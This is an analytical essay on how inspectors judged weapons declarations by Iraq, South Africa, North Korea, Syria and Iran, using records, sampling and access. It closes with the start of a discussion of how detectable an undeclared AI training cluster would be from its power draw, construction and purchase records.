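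Iraq's excavations at Al Aziziyah, which began in February 2003, uncovered the remains of 104 bombs, and UNSCOM had already verified 24. Iraq said the other 29 were at the same site, but it had not found them when the inspectors left. UNMOVIC judged from samples of other bombs that any agent still inside them would be dead.

The mustard shells are still unaccounted for. One former official suggested to the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq had kept about 500 of them, while others insisted that it had destroyed them. UNMOVIC also still could not fully verify how many chemical weapons Iraq had made, used or kept.

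The report that Iraq had trucks for making biological weapons came largely from an informant code-named Curveball. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented his account to the UN in February 2003. Curveball later admitted that he had lied, according to The Black Vault's *Iraq Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

An organization with 1,600 people, the government's files and its leaders in custody could establish that Iraq had no arsenal. It could not produce the full account that the Security Council had demanded from Iraq, because much of the evidence no longer existed by 2003. UNMOVIC blamed Iraq for this, since a state that destroys its records creates "ambiguities that may never be resolved satisfactorily". That is a fair judgment on what Iraq did in 1991, but the missing evidence also made a full account a poor test of whether Iraq was armed twelve years later.

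### Why Iraq did not clear itself

Iraq's difficulty began when it secretly destroyed weapons in 1991. In a review of its own mistakes completed in January 2006 and quoted by Time, the CIA found that the first inspections were more intrusive than Iraq's leaders had expected, and that the leaders apparently panicked. Iraq later said that it had destroyed all its VX nerve agent, along with the key ingredients and the records.

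According to Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), further revelations by Iraq made the Security Council unlikely to lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place. Saddam tried to escape this bind by admitting only what his opponents already knew. He and his advisers then conceded less and less as they came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions.

Braut-Hegghammer adds that principal-agent problems, in which a leader cannot be sure that subordinates will carry out orders, made the dilemma worse. Duelfer's description of Saddam's government suggests why these problems were so hard to overcome in Iraq. Officials survived by anticipating what Saddam wanted, and his unspoken wishes could matter more than his explicit instructions.

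*Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, Dupuis's summary of a Pentagon study of captured Iraqi records, reports that Saddam ordered his officers in late 2002 to cooperate fully with the inspectors. Men who had spent years hiding papers for him had to decide whether he meant it. Handing over a document could also be dangerous for whoever had kept it. In one captured file, the defense minister calls for an investigation into why a UN team had found documents about banned weapons. An official who feared such an investigation had good reason to burn his papers or deny having them, and inspectors would have mistaken either for government policy.

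Most Iraqi officials could not have confirmed that the weapons were gone, because Saddam kept the state of the arsenal secret from many of his closest advisers. Dupuis reports that some senior officials still thought Iraq might have weapons hidden somewhere, though none claimed direct knowledge of any. They knew that Iraq had once had large stocks and could run secret programs, and they had heard Western governments say publicly that the weapons existed. If inspectors had managed to question these men in private, they might have heard sincere suspicions about weapons that did not exist.

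### Whether Saddam was bluffing

A popular explanation is that Saddam wanted his enemies to think he was armed so that they would not attack. In June 2004 he told his FBI interviewer, George Piro, that fear of Iran was one of the main reasons he had misled the world about his weapons. The Pentagon study describes a strategy of "purposeful ambiguity" in the decade after the Gulf War, aimed at Israel, Iran and potential plotters at home.

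Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist who studies chemical and biological weapons, disputes this explanation. Like Coe and Vaynman, he argues that Iraq obstructed inspectors to protect the agencies that kept Saddam alive and in power. By the late 1990s UNSCOM was investigating how Iraq hid things, which led it to investigate the security services. Iraq had reason to worry about where the information went. It was intercepting the inspectors' phone calls and faxes, and it knew by early 1998 at the latest that UNSCOM was cooperating with Israeli intelligence.

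Koblentz and Braut-Hegghammer can both explain Iraq's behavior without assuming it was bluffing. In Koblentz's account, Iraq turned inspectors away deliberately to guard something else, and doubt about its weapons was a side effect. In Braut-Hegghammer's account, doubt could arise even when Saddam wanted to remove it, because confessing was risky and his officials did not reliably follow his orders. The accounts also fit different kinds of obstruction. Koblentz's explains a blocked gate at a security headquarters better than it explains a missing production record.

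Saddam's statement is weak evidence that he was bluffing about having weapons. He was a prisoner concerned about his legacy, and saying he had outwitted Iran was more flattering than admitting he had lost his country over missing records. The captured documents are stronger evidence. In them, Saddam and other officials worry that Israel might attack if it learned that Iraq had no banned weapons. But this fear doesn't show that they planned to appear armed, and Iraq's official position throughout was that the weapons were gone.

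If Saddam did keep others guessing, he may have thought it would do him little harm in Washington. The Foreign Service Journal suggests that he knew the true state of his programs and felt the United States must know it too. After the September 11 attacks, he began to fear that the Americans would turn on him, and he changed his approach. The Pentagon study concluded that he was trying to convince one audience that the weapons were gone and another that he still had them. By late 2002, the audience he wanted to convince that the weapons were gone mattered far more, but it no longer believed him.

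### The "nerve agents" recording

On 5 February 2003 Powell played the Security Council recordings of three conversations between Iraqi officers that US intelligence had intercepted. In one, a Republican Guard commander told another to remove the expression "nerve agents" wherever it came up. Powell presented this as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons from the inspectors, and an army without nerve agents would seem to have no reason to delete the words.

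The Pentagon study reached a different conclusion after two years of research on captured documents and interrogations of senior Iraqis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Saddam's Delusions*. It found that Saddam wanted to deny President Bush any excuse for war. In its interpretation, the officers were clearing away "lingering traces of weapons fielded in the past", and US intelligence mistook this for an attempt to hide weapons Iraq still had.

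Bayes' rule helps locate the error. Suppose an army hiding nerve agents had a 30% chance of issuing such an order, and an army without any had a 1% chance. The likelihood ratio is 30, so the recording raises the probability of hidden nerve agents from 50% to 97%. But if the second army had been told to remove anything that might look like a violation, its chance of issuing the order might be 20%. The ratio would then be 1.5, and the same recording would raise the probability only to 60%.

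Powell's analysts understood how an army hiding banned weapons would behave, but misjudged how one without them would. Although they could hardly have known about Saddam's instructions at the time, they could have asked why else an officer might give such an order.

Iraq had no stockpile, so the officers cannot have been hiding one, but that doesn't prove they were trying to help the inspectors. Deleting the words would have made it harder for inspectors to learn which units had once held nerve agents, and UNMOVIC was asking for old military papers. An army that edits its files to look compliant may destroy evidence that could have cleared it.

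Powell also identified trucks at two sites as decontamination vehicles for chemical weapons. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Powell's case for war*, Norwegian inspector Jorn Siljeholm later said that every such vehicle UN teams were led to turned out to be a water truck or a fire engine.

### The CIA's review of its mistake

The CIA's 2006 review, *Misreading Intentions*, found that analysts had been making this kind of error since the mid-1990s. When Hussein Kamel, the head of Iraq's weapons programs, defected in August 1995, Iraq's leaders feared he would reveal everything. The CIA came to believe they then gave up widespread deception and adopted a policy of disclosure. By the end of 1995, according to a passage of the review quoted by the National Security Archive, Iraq's statements were "for the most part, accurate".

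Analysts were used to what they called "cheat and retreat", in which Iraq lied until inspectors caught it and then admitted as little as possible. The review describes later steps as "clumsy but genuine Iraqi moves toward transparency", but at the time they seemed to confirm that Iraq could and would hide its programs. Each admission was evidence both that Iraq had lied before and that it might have stopped, and analysts gave too much weight to the earlier lies.

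The change was hard to detect from Iraq's admissions in 1995, because a government still hiding weapons would also have hurried to admit whatever it thought Kamel was about to reveal. Iraq was also not fully open afterwards. In 1997, according to UNMOVIC's history, inspectors identified 325 pieces of production equipment and 275 tons of chemical ingredients that Iraq had kept from its old chemical weapons program.

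The review's criticism of the analysts is therefore quite narrow. It faults them for spending too little time on the possibility that Iraq had changed, and for focusing on what mattered to the United States rather than what a paranoid dictatorship would want to protect. Saddam also misjudged what the inspectors could do and how other governments would respond, according to coverage of the review posted by the National Security Archive.

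*Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance*, a study of US intelligence on Iraq's nuclear program, puts more of the blame on politics. It argues that successive administrations had treated Iraq as a leading enemy since the early 1990s, and that the CIA focused on the few things it did not know about the nuclear program while ignoring how thoroughly the IAEA had dismantled it. The available record contains no sign that anyone considered whether disarmament had worked, though the study acknowledges that much of the record is still secret.

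British government minutes from July 2002 support the political explanation. They record the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service reporting, after talks in Washington, that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". If that was true, better disclosures would not have helped Iraq much. But politics can't be the whole explanation, because UNMOVIC, which was not looking for a reason to go to war, also presumed that Iraq might still have thousands of liters of anthrax.

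### Judging inspections from one country

In September 1991 inspectors visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main plant for making biological agents, and a laboratory found no trace of such agents in their samples. They suspected that Iraq had planned to use the plant for weapons because it had air defenses and bunkers and was in a remote location. But they assumed that its safety measures were too poor for work with dangerous germs, when in fact Iraq had accepted the risk. The inspectors did not get an admission until July 1995, after they had traced Iraq's imports of growth medium.

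Intelligence agencies did no better. Governments gave UN inspectors the names of many suspected biological weapons sites, but Al Hakam was not among them, and none of the sites that inspectors visited on these tips had been part of the program.

The inspectors missed a real biological program for almost four years and later suspected Iraq of keeping anthrax that it had probably destroyed. Both errors occurred in one country, whose officials had a decade of practice at dealing with inspectors, so they can't be used to estimate how often inspections elsewhere go wrong.

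## South Africa, North Korea, Syria and Iran compared

South Africa is the best-known example of a state that cleared itself. It built and dismantled nuclear bombs in secret, then let inspectors in and convinced them within two years that the program was over. North Korea and Syria also submitted declarations, but inspectors never accepted them as complete, and both states were hiding something. Iran's case is still open. Comparing what each state declared, what records it had and how much it let inspectors see helps explain why South Africa succeeded.

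### South Africa's uranium

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991, promising not to have nuclear weapons. On 16 September it signed an agreement requiring it to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA. Four days later, the agency's member states passed a resolution asking inspectors to verify that South Africa's declaration was complete. Inspectors had discovered Iraq's hidden nuclear program that same summer, and governments did not want to accept another declaration without checking it.

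The inspectors started in November 1991. According to *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), they examined operating and accounting records from when the plants were running, and analyzed the material that South Africa still had. The country had a large nuclear industry, so the work took months. The inspectors also needed a lot of help from South African officials, who had to open closed plants and old archives.

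The most important task was to work out how much enriched uranium South Africa had made. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that bombs need. An enrichment plant splits it into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste, called tails, with less. No uranium-235 disappears along the way, so the amount going in must equal the amount coming out. Inspectors can therefore calculate the product (P) from the natural uranium the plant used (F):

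P = F × (f − w) / (p − w)

Here f, p and w are the shares of uranium-235 in the natural uranium, the product and the tails.

Suppose a plant used 100,000 kilograms of natural uranium to make a product that was 90% uranium-235. If the tails contained 0.45% uranium-235, the plant made about 291 kilograms of product. If they contained 0.40%, it made about 347 kilograms. The difference of 56 kilograms is roughly what one of South Africa's bombs needed, so an inspector who wrongly assumed 0.40% would suspect an honest state of hiding enough uranium for a bomb.

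Inspectors therefore need to know what the plant's waste contained over many years, which they can learn from daily operating records. South Africa's first balances left an apparent gap. IAEA inspectors went back through the records with the plant's staff to reconstruct what it had produced, rather than assuming that the gap was a hidden stock.

On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built and then destroyed a small nuclear arsenal. Von Baeckmann and colleagues count seven bombs, while other accounts give six because South Africa never finished the seventh. The IAEA added nuclear weapons experts to its inspection team and had the team also examine the former weapons program. South Africa invited the inspectors to every site connected with that program, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), a study of disarmament in South Africa, Iraq and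 Libya.

In September 1993 the IAEA reported to its member states that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared, allowing for the uncertainty normal in such old data. It had found no indication that the declared inventory was incomplete, or that South Africa had not fully ended and dismantled its weapons program. Although the agency had searched hard, it did not say that nothing could be hidden.

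The IAEA also reached this conclusion about the weapons before it had finished all its accounting. Heinonen (2014), in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, notes that inspectors were still checking whether South Africa had declared all its low-enriched uranium, which is suitable for power stations but not for bombs.

South Africa's behavior had much in common with Iraq's. It destroyed its weapons with no international inspectors present and said nothing about them for 20 months after joining the treaty. South Africa said it had also destroyed the weapon components, drawings and computer software, according to a notice written at the time and republished as *South Africa* (2023). An accuser could have treated the missing drawings much as the White House treated Iraq's missing records.

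South Africa melted down its bombs' uranium cores and stored the metal. Inspectors could therefore weigh the fissile material, which every nuclear bomb needs, and compare the amount with the enrichment plant's records, even without the bombs' drawings. Iraq had left its inspectors only fragments and contaminated soil.

Confession also carried less risk for South Africa. De Klerk's government was negotiating an end to apartheid and wanted to rejoin the world economy, and no great power was threatening to overthrow it. By the time of the announcement, inspectors had spent more than a year checking its uranium accounts. These circumstances favored confession under the condition given earlier, because relief was likely and the punishment would be small. Saddam Hussein had reason to expect severe punishment and little chance of relief.

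### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992. It submitted its declaration on 4 May, and inspections began that month. At the "Radiochemical Laboratory", a nearly finished plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, North Korea showed inspectors some plutonium and liquid waste. It said both came from a single round of processing in 1990, according to an IAEA report from the time.

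The inspectors took samples, which let them test that story without relying on North Korean paperwork. Plutonium comes in several forms, or isotopes, and their proportions depend on how long the fuel was in the reactor. Processing leaves a little plutonium in the waste. If the product and the waste came from the same fuel, both should contain the isotopes in the same proportions.

By measuring the americium in plutonium, a laboratory can also estimate when the plutonium was extracted. One isotope, plutonium-241, slowly decays into the element americium, with half of it gone after about 14 years. Processing removes the americium, so any found later has formed since then. About 5% of the plutonium-241 has decayed after one year, and about 9% after two.

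The IAEA found a mismatch between the plutonium and the waste in its samples, which did not fit a single round of processing. This suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared. Inspectors could not tell from the samples how much more, because a few specks are enough to reveal another batch, whether it weighed grams or kilograms. To estimate its size, they needed to examine the rest of the waste.

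The United States then gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures in North Korea that looked like nuclear waste storage sites. According to an account on a United Nations website, North Korea had planted trees and used other camouflage to disguise them. IAEA officials had already visited one of the buildings in September 1992 but had been unable to take samples from its underground level.

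Hans Blix, who then ran the IAEA, raised the matter with North Korea's atomic energy minister in Vienna that winter. According to the IAEA's record of his account, he asked North Korea to honor an earlier invitation to see sites, declared or not, but was not yet demanding a formal inspection. The North Koreans replied that taking samples on such a visit would not be "normal". They later refused all access, saying the buildings were military.

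Blix formally demanded a special inspection, the IAEA's strongest tool for undeclared sites, and North Korea rejected it. The agency's board backed him on 25 February 1993. In March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The used fuel in North Korea's reactor was one more physical record. By sampling selected fuel rods, inspectors could have learned how long the fuel had been there and whether North Korea had replaced some of it earlier. But in May 1994 North Korea was unloading the reactor without letting them sample the rods properly. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994) reported Blix's warning that the IAEA might soon be unable to verify whether North Korea had diverted plutonium.

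North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, so the suspicion that it wanted a bomb was correct. Nobody outside the country has established how much plutonium it had hidden in 1992, and the test did not settle this because North Korea had extracted more by then.

Most of the evidence against Iraq consisted of gaps in its accounts, whereas North Korea's account conflicted with its own nuclear material. It is hard to see why the plutonium and waste would not match if the declaration was accurate, although a badly informed official might have signed a false one by mistake. Such a contradiction is therefore much stronger evidence against a state than a missing file.

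North Korea's refusal of access is harder to judge. Coe and Vaynman's argument about military secrets applies here too, since an innocent government might well keep foreign inspectors out of a military building. But North Korea had landscaped one of the sites during the inspections, and it refused access when samples could have explained the discrepancy.

### What the additional protocol added

By 1993 the IAEA had missed a hidden program in Iraq and had detected a false declaration by North Korea but could not follow it up. In South Africa, it had learned that it could check whether a declaration was complete if the state opened its archives and sites. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations, people who worked on safeguards trace the additional protocol to these three cases. The IAEA's board approved a model text for the protocol in 1997.

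The basic safeguards agreement mostly covers nuclear material. Under the protocol, a state must also declare other things a secret program would need, including its uranium mines, its workshops that make parts for enrichment machines, and its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if that research involves no nuclear material. It must describe every building on its nuclear sites and what it is used for. It must also report exports of specialized equipment and, if asked, confirm imports, so that the IAEA can compare one country's sales with another's purchases.

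These extra declarations make it harder to keep a false account consistent. A state hiding an enrichment plant would now have to leave out the plant, the workshop that supplied it and the research that led to it. It would also need its foreign suppliers to keep quiet. If the IAEA learns independently about any one of these, it may discover the rest.

The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access". They can go to any place on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection. They can check that a closed plant is really closed, and visit other declared places, such as mines and workshops, if they find an inconsistency. They can also take swabs to test for traces of uranium or plutonium. A state may restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial or security secrets, but it must still let them answer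 the question that prompted the visit.

This standing access does not give inspectors a right to search the whole country, and they may not use it to check every declaration mechanically. At a place the state has not declared, the protocol lets them ask to take environmental samples. If the state cannot provide access, it must try to satisfy them another way, for example by allowing samples from a neighbouring location.

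A determined North Korea could have refused these visits as well, but refusing them would have been stronger evidence of guilt than refusing a special inspection. Suppose a guilty state would refuse either kind of inspection half the time. If 40% of innocent states would also refuse a rare and humiliating special inspection, the likelihood ratio of a refusal is 0.5 / 0.4, or 1.25, which hardly raises suspicion. If visits are routine and only 5% of innocent states would refuse one, the ratio is 10. Routine access also makes it easier for an innocent state to agree, because agreeing no longer looks like giving in to an accusation.

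With the protocol in force, the IAEA can consider drawing its broader conclusion that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The conclusion covers a single year, so the agency has to reassess it annually, and it is not a prediction of what the state will do next.

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. Of these, 137 had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. For 75 of them, including Morocco for the first time, the agency drew the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared.

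The lack of a broader conclusion often means that the IAEA has not finished its work, and it is not an accusation. A state may wait years for the conclusion. The IAEA can take that long because most of these countries face no imminent invasion. A state under acute suspicion needs an answer much faster, and it may not have had a protocol in force during the important events.

### Syria's chemical declaration

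Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, shortly after a sarin attack killed roughly 1,400 people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. The convention obliged it to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons. Bashar al-Assad's government declared 26 locations. By the following year its declared chemicals had left the country for destruction, and inspectors eventually verified that all 27 declared production facilities had been destroyed.

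The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, confirmed much of the declaration but never accepted it as complete. Its inspectors had reported 26 unresolved issues since 2014. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), only seven had been settled by May 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

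Chemical attacks in Syria continued after the declared stock was gone. Without them, the OPCW would have had only these gaps as evidence, and Syria might have looked like Iraq. In 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the chemical weapons used in three attacks in March 2017, and to resolve the other issues. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the member states suspended several of its rights, including its vote.

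Inspectors could not find Syria's missing weapons while Assad controlled what they saw. Fadel Abdulghany, who heads a Syrian human rights group, writes in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (2026) that the inspectors had long suspected fraud but lacked material proof. So for more than ten years, their failure to find a stockpile was only weak evidence that Syria had none.

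Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. The OPCW had information about more than 100 places, besides the 26 declared ones, that might have had a role in the chemical weapons program. Between March 2025 and May 2026 its teams visited more than 20 locations, collected 19 samples and interviewed former chemical weapons experts. Samples from rotting, buried barrels contained one chemical warfare agent, and a second set contained another.

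In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites in northern coastal and central Syria, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Abdulghany reports more than 70 munitions and ingredients for sarin. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

Syria has since added 42 of the bombs to its declaration, and the OPCW verified their destruction in August. The organization had not verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. By October, Syria said it had handed over about 100,000 documents (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*). The Syrian state news agency reported that inspectors identified more suspected production or weapons equipment in early November (Ibrahim,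 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

The May discovery proved that the old declaration was false, which is much easier than establishing what a true one would contain. UN News was premature in describing the discovery as closing a long-standing gap, because the OPCW had visited only a fraction of the suspected places and in March 2026 was just starting a full inventory of the program. France told the Security Council that inspectors were only beginning to uncover what Assad had hidden. Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame and said the organization had compromised itself long ago.

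The new government inherited Assad's legal obligations without complete knowledge of his weapons, so it too can fail to account for some of them, even if it hides nothing. In early 2026 it was investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo that it had reported to the inspectors. Any inspector would have suspected concealment if this had happened under Assad. Theft or disorder is a more plausible explanation now because the new government has opened its archives and shown inspectors where to look, though that explanation still needs checking.

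The OPCW rewarded Syria's cooperation without waiting for a full account, which the Security Council never managed to do with Iraq. Under the 2021 decision, Syria could recover its rights only after completing every measure the OPCW had demanded, including settling all the old issues. In November 2025 the member states allowed the executive council to restore the rights on the basis of progress. Syria had completed none of the measures as of May 2026, but the council restored its rights that July, a decision reported in Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

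### Iran's past work and its missing uranium

Iran has always said that its nuclear program is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments believe it had an organized weapons program until 2003. Inspectors later found traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared, and spent years asking where the uranium had come from and where it had gone.

*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA's fullest answer on Iran, concluded that several undeclared sites had belonged to an organized nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. The agency could not determine what happened to material and contaminated equipment that Iran had kept until 2018 at one of the sites, a warehouse at Turquzabad. It also reported that it had no credible indication that such a program was continuing.

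Iran's old declarations had been false, and its explanations had not satisfied inspectors, partly because it had cleaned up places they wanted to examine. None of that proved that Iran was building a bomb in 2025. But inspectors had also measured Iran's stock of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a material that no ordinary power station needs. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said he could not give an assurance that Iran's nuclear program was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped resolve the outstanding issues.

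On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined the bombing, and the war lasted 12 days.

Inspectors have still not seen Iran's enrichment plant. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA told its members in November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats think it may be in a tunnel network that was among the targets. Iran has technically declared the plant, but the declaration provides little reassurance because inspectors cannot check it.

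Inspectors returned to many undamaged sites in Iran in the autumn of 2025, as Grossi told the IAEA's board that November. Iran has not let them into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and also included strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In the quarter before the board met in November 2026, the IAEA inspected only the Bushehr power station in Iran, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

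Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. That is the most recent estimate, and news reports often present it as Iran's current stock. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) explains that the IAEA cannot establish the stock's present size, composition or location.

Iran's stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA's bomb threshold for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so the stock was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors are supposed to verify such material every month, but by November 2026 they had missed about 17 checks in a row.

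For Iran's material balance, the IAEA knows the stock at the start of the period and almost nothing else. It has not measured what is left, and it doesn't know whether Iran has moved, enriched or lost any of it. If inspectors found the containers, they could count and sample them, which would help a great deal. Even then, the bombing may have left some material that nobody can ever account for.

If inspectors return and find 380 kilograms, the missing 61 would contain about 37 kilograms of uranium-235, more than the IAEA's threshold. Iran might say the missing uranium is under a collapsed tunnel or mixed with rubble. That might be true, or Iran might have taken some away. Iraq created most of its own uncertainty by secretly blowing up weapons. In Iran, other governments' bombs may have destroyed the evidence that could show whether its account is true.

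Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA it could not discuss letting inspectors return while the US president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. Iran also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program, and asked for assurances that the agency would keep what it learned confidential. Iran says it will resume its obligations when conditions permit.

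These reasons would make equally good sense for a government hiding uranium to build a bomb and for one that only wanted to keep the uranium from being bombed again. An outsider can therefore infer less from Iran's refusal than from a refusal in peacetime, which is the trade-off between assurance and exposure that Coe and Vaynman described. The United States, Britain, France and Germany see the refusal differently. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that they accused Iran of "stonewalling".

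Weak evidence that a state has a covert program is not evidence that it has none, and the uncertainty grows with time. In June 2025 inspectors knew how much highly enriched uranium Iran had and roughly where it was. Each month without access gives Iran more opportunity to do something with it, so a government that was fairly reassured by the IAEA's 2025 findings about current weapons work has less reason to be reassured now. The IAEA has suggested that Iran begin with "technical and gradual measures", which might let it restore some confidence without exposing everything at once.

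### What South Africa had that the others lacked

| State | What it declared | Records | Access | Gap | What proved true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1991–1993 | Its nuclear material, and later its past weapons | Plant records survived, weapon drawings did not | All sites of the old program | Uranium balance, small enough to explain | No sign of hidden material |
| North Korea, 1992–1994 | Plutonium from one round of processing | Too few to explain the samples | Two key sites refused | Plutonium and waste did not match | It built nuclear weapons, but the amount hidden in 1992 is unknown |
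| Syria, since 2013 | 26 locations | Withheld by Assad, opened by his successors | Restricted until December 2024, wide since | 19 of 26 issues open in May 2026 | Hidden bombs, rockets and chemicals |
| Iran, to November 2026 | Its uranium stock and plants, one of them never inspected | Verified figures end in June 2025 | None to the bombed sites | Stock unverified, old questions unresolved | Not yet known |

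South Africa had good records of its uranium, a government that had changed course, open sites and an accounting gap small enough for measurement error to explain. It was cleared with all of these in place at once, so its case alone is not enough to determine which mattered most. Its records might have been enough without the change of course, or the change of course might have made inspectors more patient with the records.

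The conditions also depend on each other. Good records make a gap smaller, and open access lets inspectors find them. A government that has really changed course is more likely to offer both. Some of the apparent causes of South Africa's success may therefore be results of its innocence, since a state with hidden bombs would have had much stronger reasons to keep its archives closed.

Iraq's case suggests that access alone is not enough. By early 2003 inspectors could go almost anywhere in the country, but Iraq still could not prove that it had no covert weapons program.

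Syria is a more useful comparison because its government changed between November 2024 and the spring of 2025, while the weapons, the documents and the inspectors' list of questions stayed much the same. The inspectors then learned more in about 14 months than in the ten years before, so political change and the access that came with it probably made a large difference. The effects of the two are difficult to separate. And because the regime the inspectors exposed was guilty, the case does not show that the same openness would clear an innocent one.

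A state can disarm without a change of government, as South Africa's white-minority government did when it dismantled the bombs it had built. But its leaders no longer pursued the goals those bombs were built to serve. North Korea and Assad's Syria still wanted their weapons. Iran's leaders say they never wanted any, and outsiders have no direct way to check that.

Inspectors had strong reason to pursue gaps in North Korea and Syria, even though Iraq's case alone might suggest that they make too much of them. In North Korea, a few samples exposed a false declaration 14 years before the first nuclear test. In Syria, inspectors kept 19 questions open for years while the government insisted that it had declared everything. In South Africa, however, the apparent gap in the uranium balance did not turn out to be a hidden stock.

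If we count Iraq and leave out Iran, whose case is unresolved, two of the four states with gaps were hiding weapons or weapons material and two were not. Four cases are too few to show how often a gap means that a state is hiding something. Even if these were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

These four cases are famous because they led to crises, wars or startling confessions, so they are not a random sample. Most discrepancies that the IAEA resolves in an ordinary year attract no attention, and neither does successful concealment. In 2004, soon after its additional protocol took effect, South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny quantity of uranium. The IAEA investigated and later gave the country its broader conclusion, and few people outside the field remember the episode.

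## How visible and how countable a hidden training cluster would be

No government has yet had to convince inspectors that it has no hidden training cluster, so there are no past cases to draw on, as there are for weapons. But engineers know how much power AI chips draw, and researchers have learned to find data centers in satellite images and to estimate how many chips the factories have sold. These measurements give some idea of what a search for undeclared compute would find. This matters to an innocent state because a search that finds nothing can help clear it only if that search would probably have found a real cluster.

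### Power, heat and construction

An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts with its share of the server around it. The servers for a cluster of 100,000 would therefore need about 130 megawatts. *AI Supercomputers*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts the power of xAI's Colossus supercomputer in Memphis at 280 megawatts in mid-2025. Colossus then had roughly the computing power of 200,000 H100s, so it used a similar amount of power, 1.4 kilowatts, for the equivalent of each H100.

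The rest of the site needs power too. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14% for other computing equipment, and then 20% to 40% for cooling and electrical losses. At those rates, a site with 100,000 H100s would need roughly 180 to 210 megawatts, about as much as 200,000 American homes use.

Other chips need more or less power for the same work. Researchers usually give a cluster's size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its performance. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2, also in Memphis, uses about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, by Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own chips and uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A hidden cluster of Chinese chips would therefore be easier to find than one built from the newest American designs, because it would draw about two and a half times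 as much power for the same computing.

Large data centers usually release their heat through outdoor equipment. Epoch AI's researchers look for rectangular cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. A warehouse can be just as big, but it has loading bays and trucks along its sides.

Construction also reveals a site, often long before any training can start there. Free satellite images are sharp enough to show land clearing. At Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that builders of the largest sites took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt.

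Such a project also leaves purchase records. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so a site with 100,000 H100s would cost between $5 billion and $6 billion. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the records of data center suppliers, because a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips.

Staff are a less reliable sign. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, cites estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. If several dozen of those people left their jobs and stopped publishing, rivals might notice, as Flyorov noticed the missing papers on fission. But millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, so a state that only wanted to repeat what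 others had done could probably recruit people no foreign agency was watching.

### Epoch AI's map of data centers

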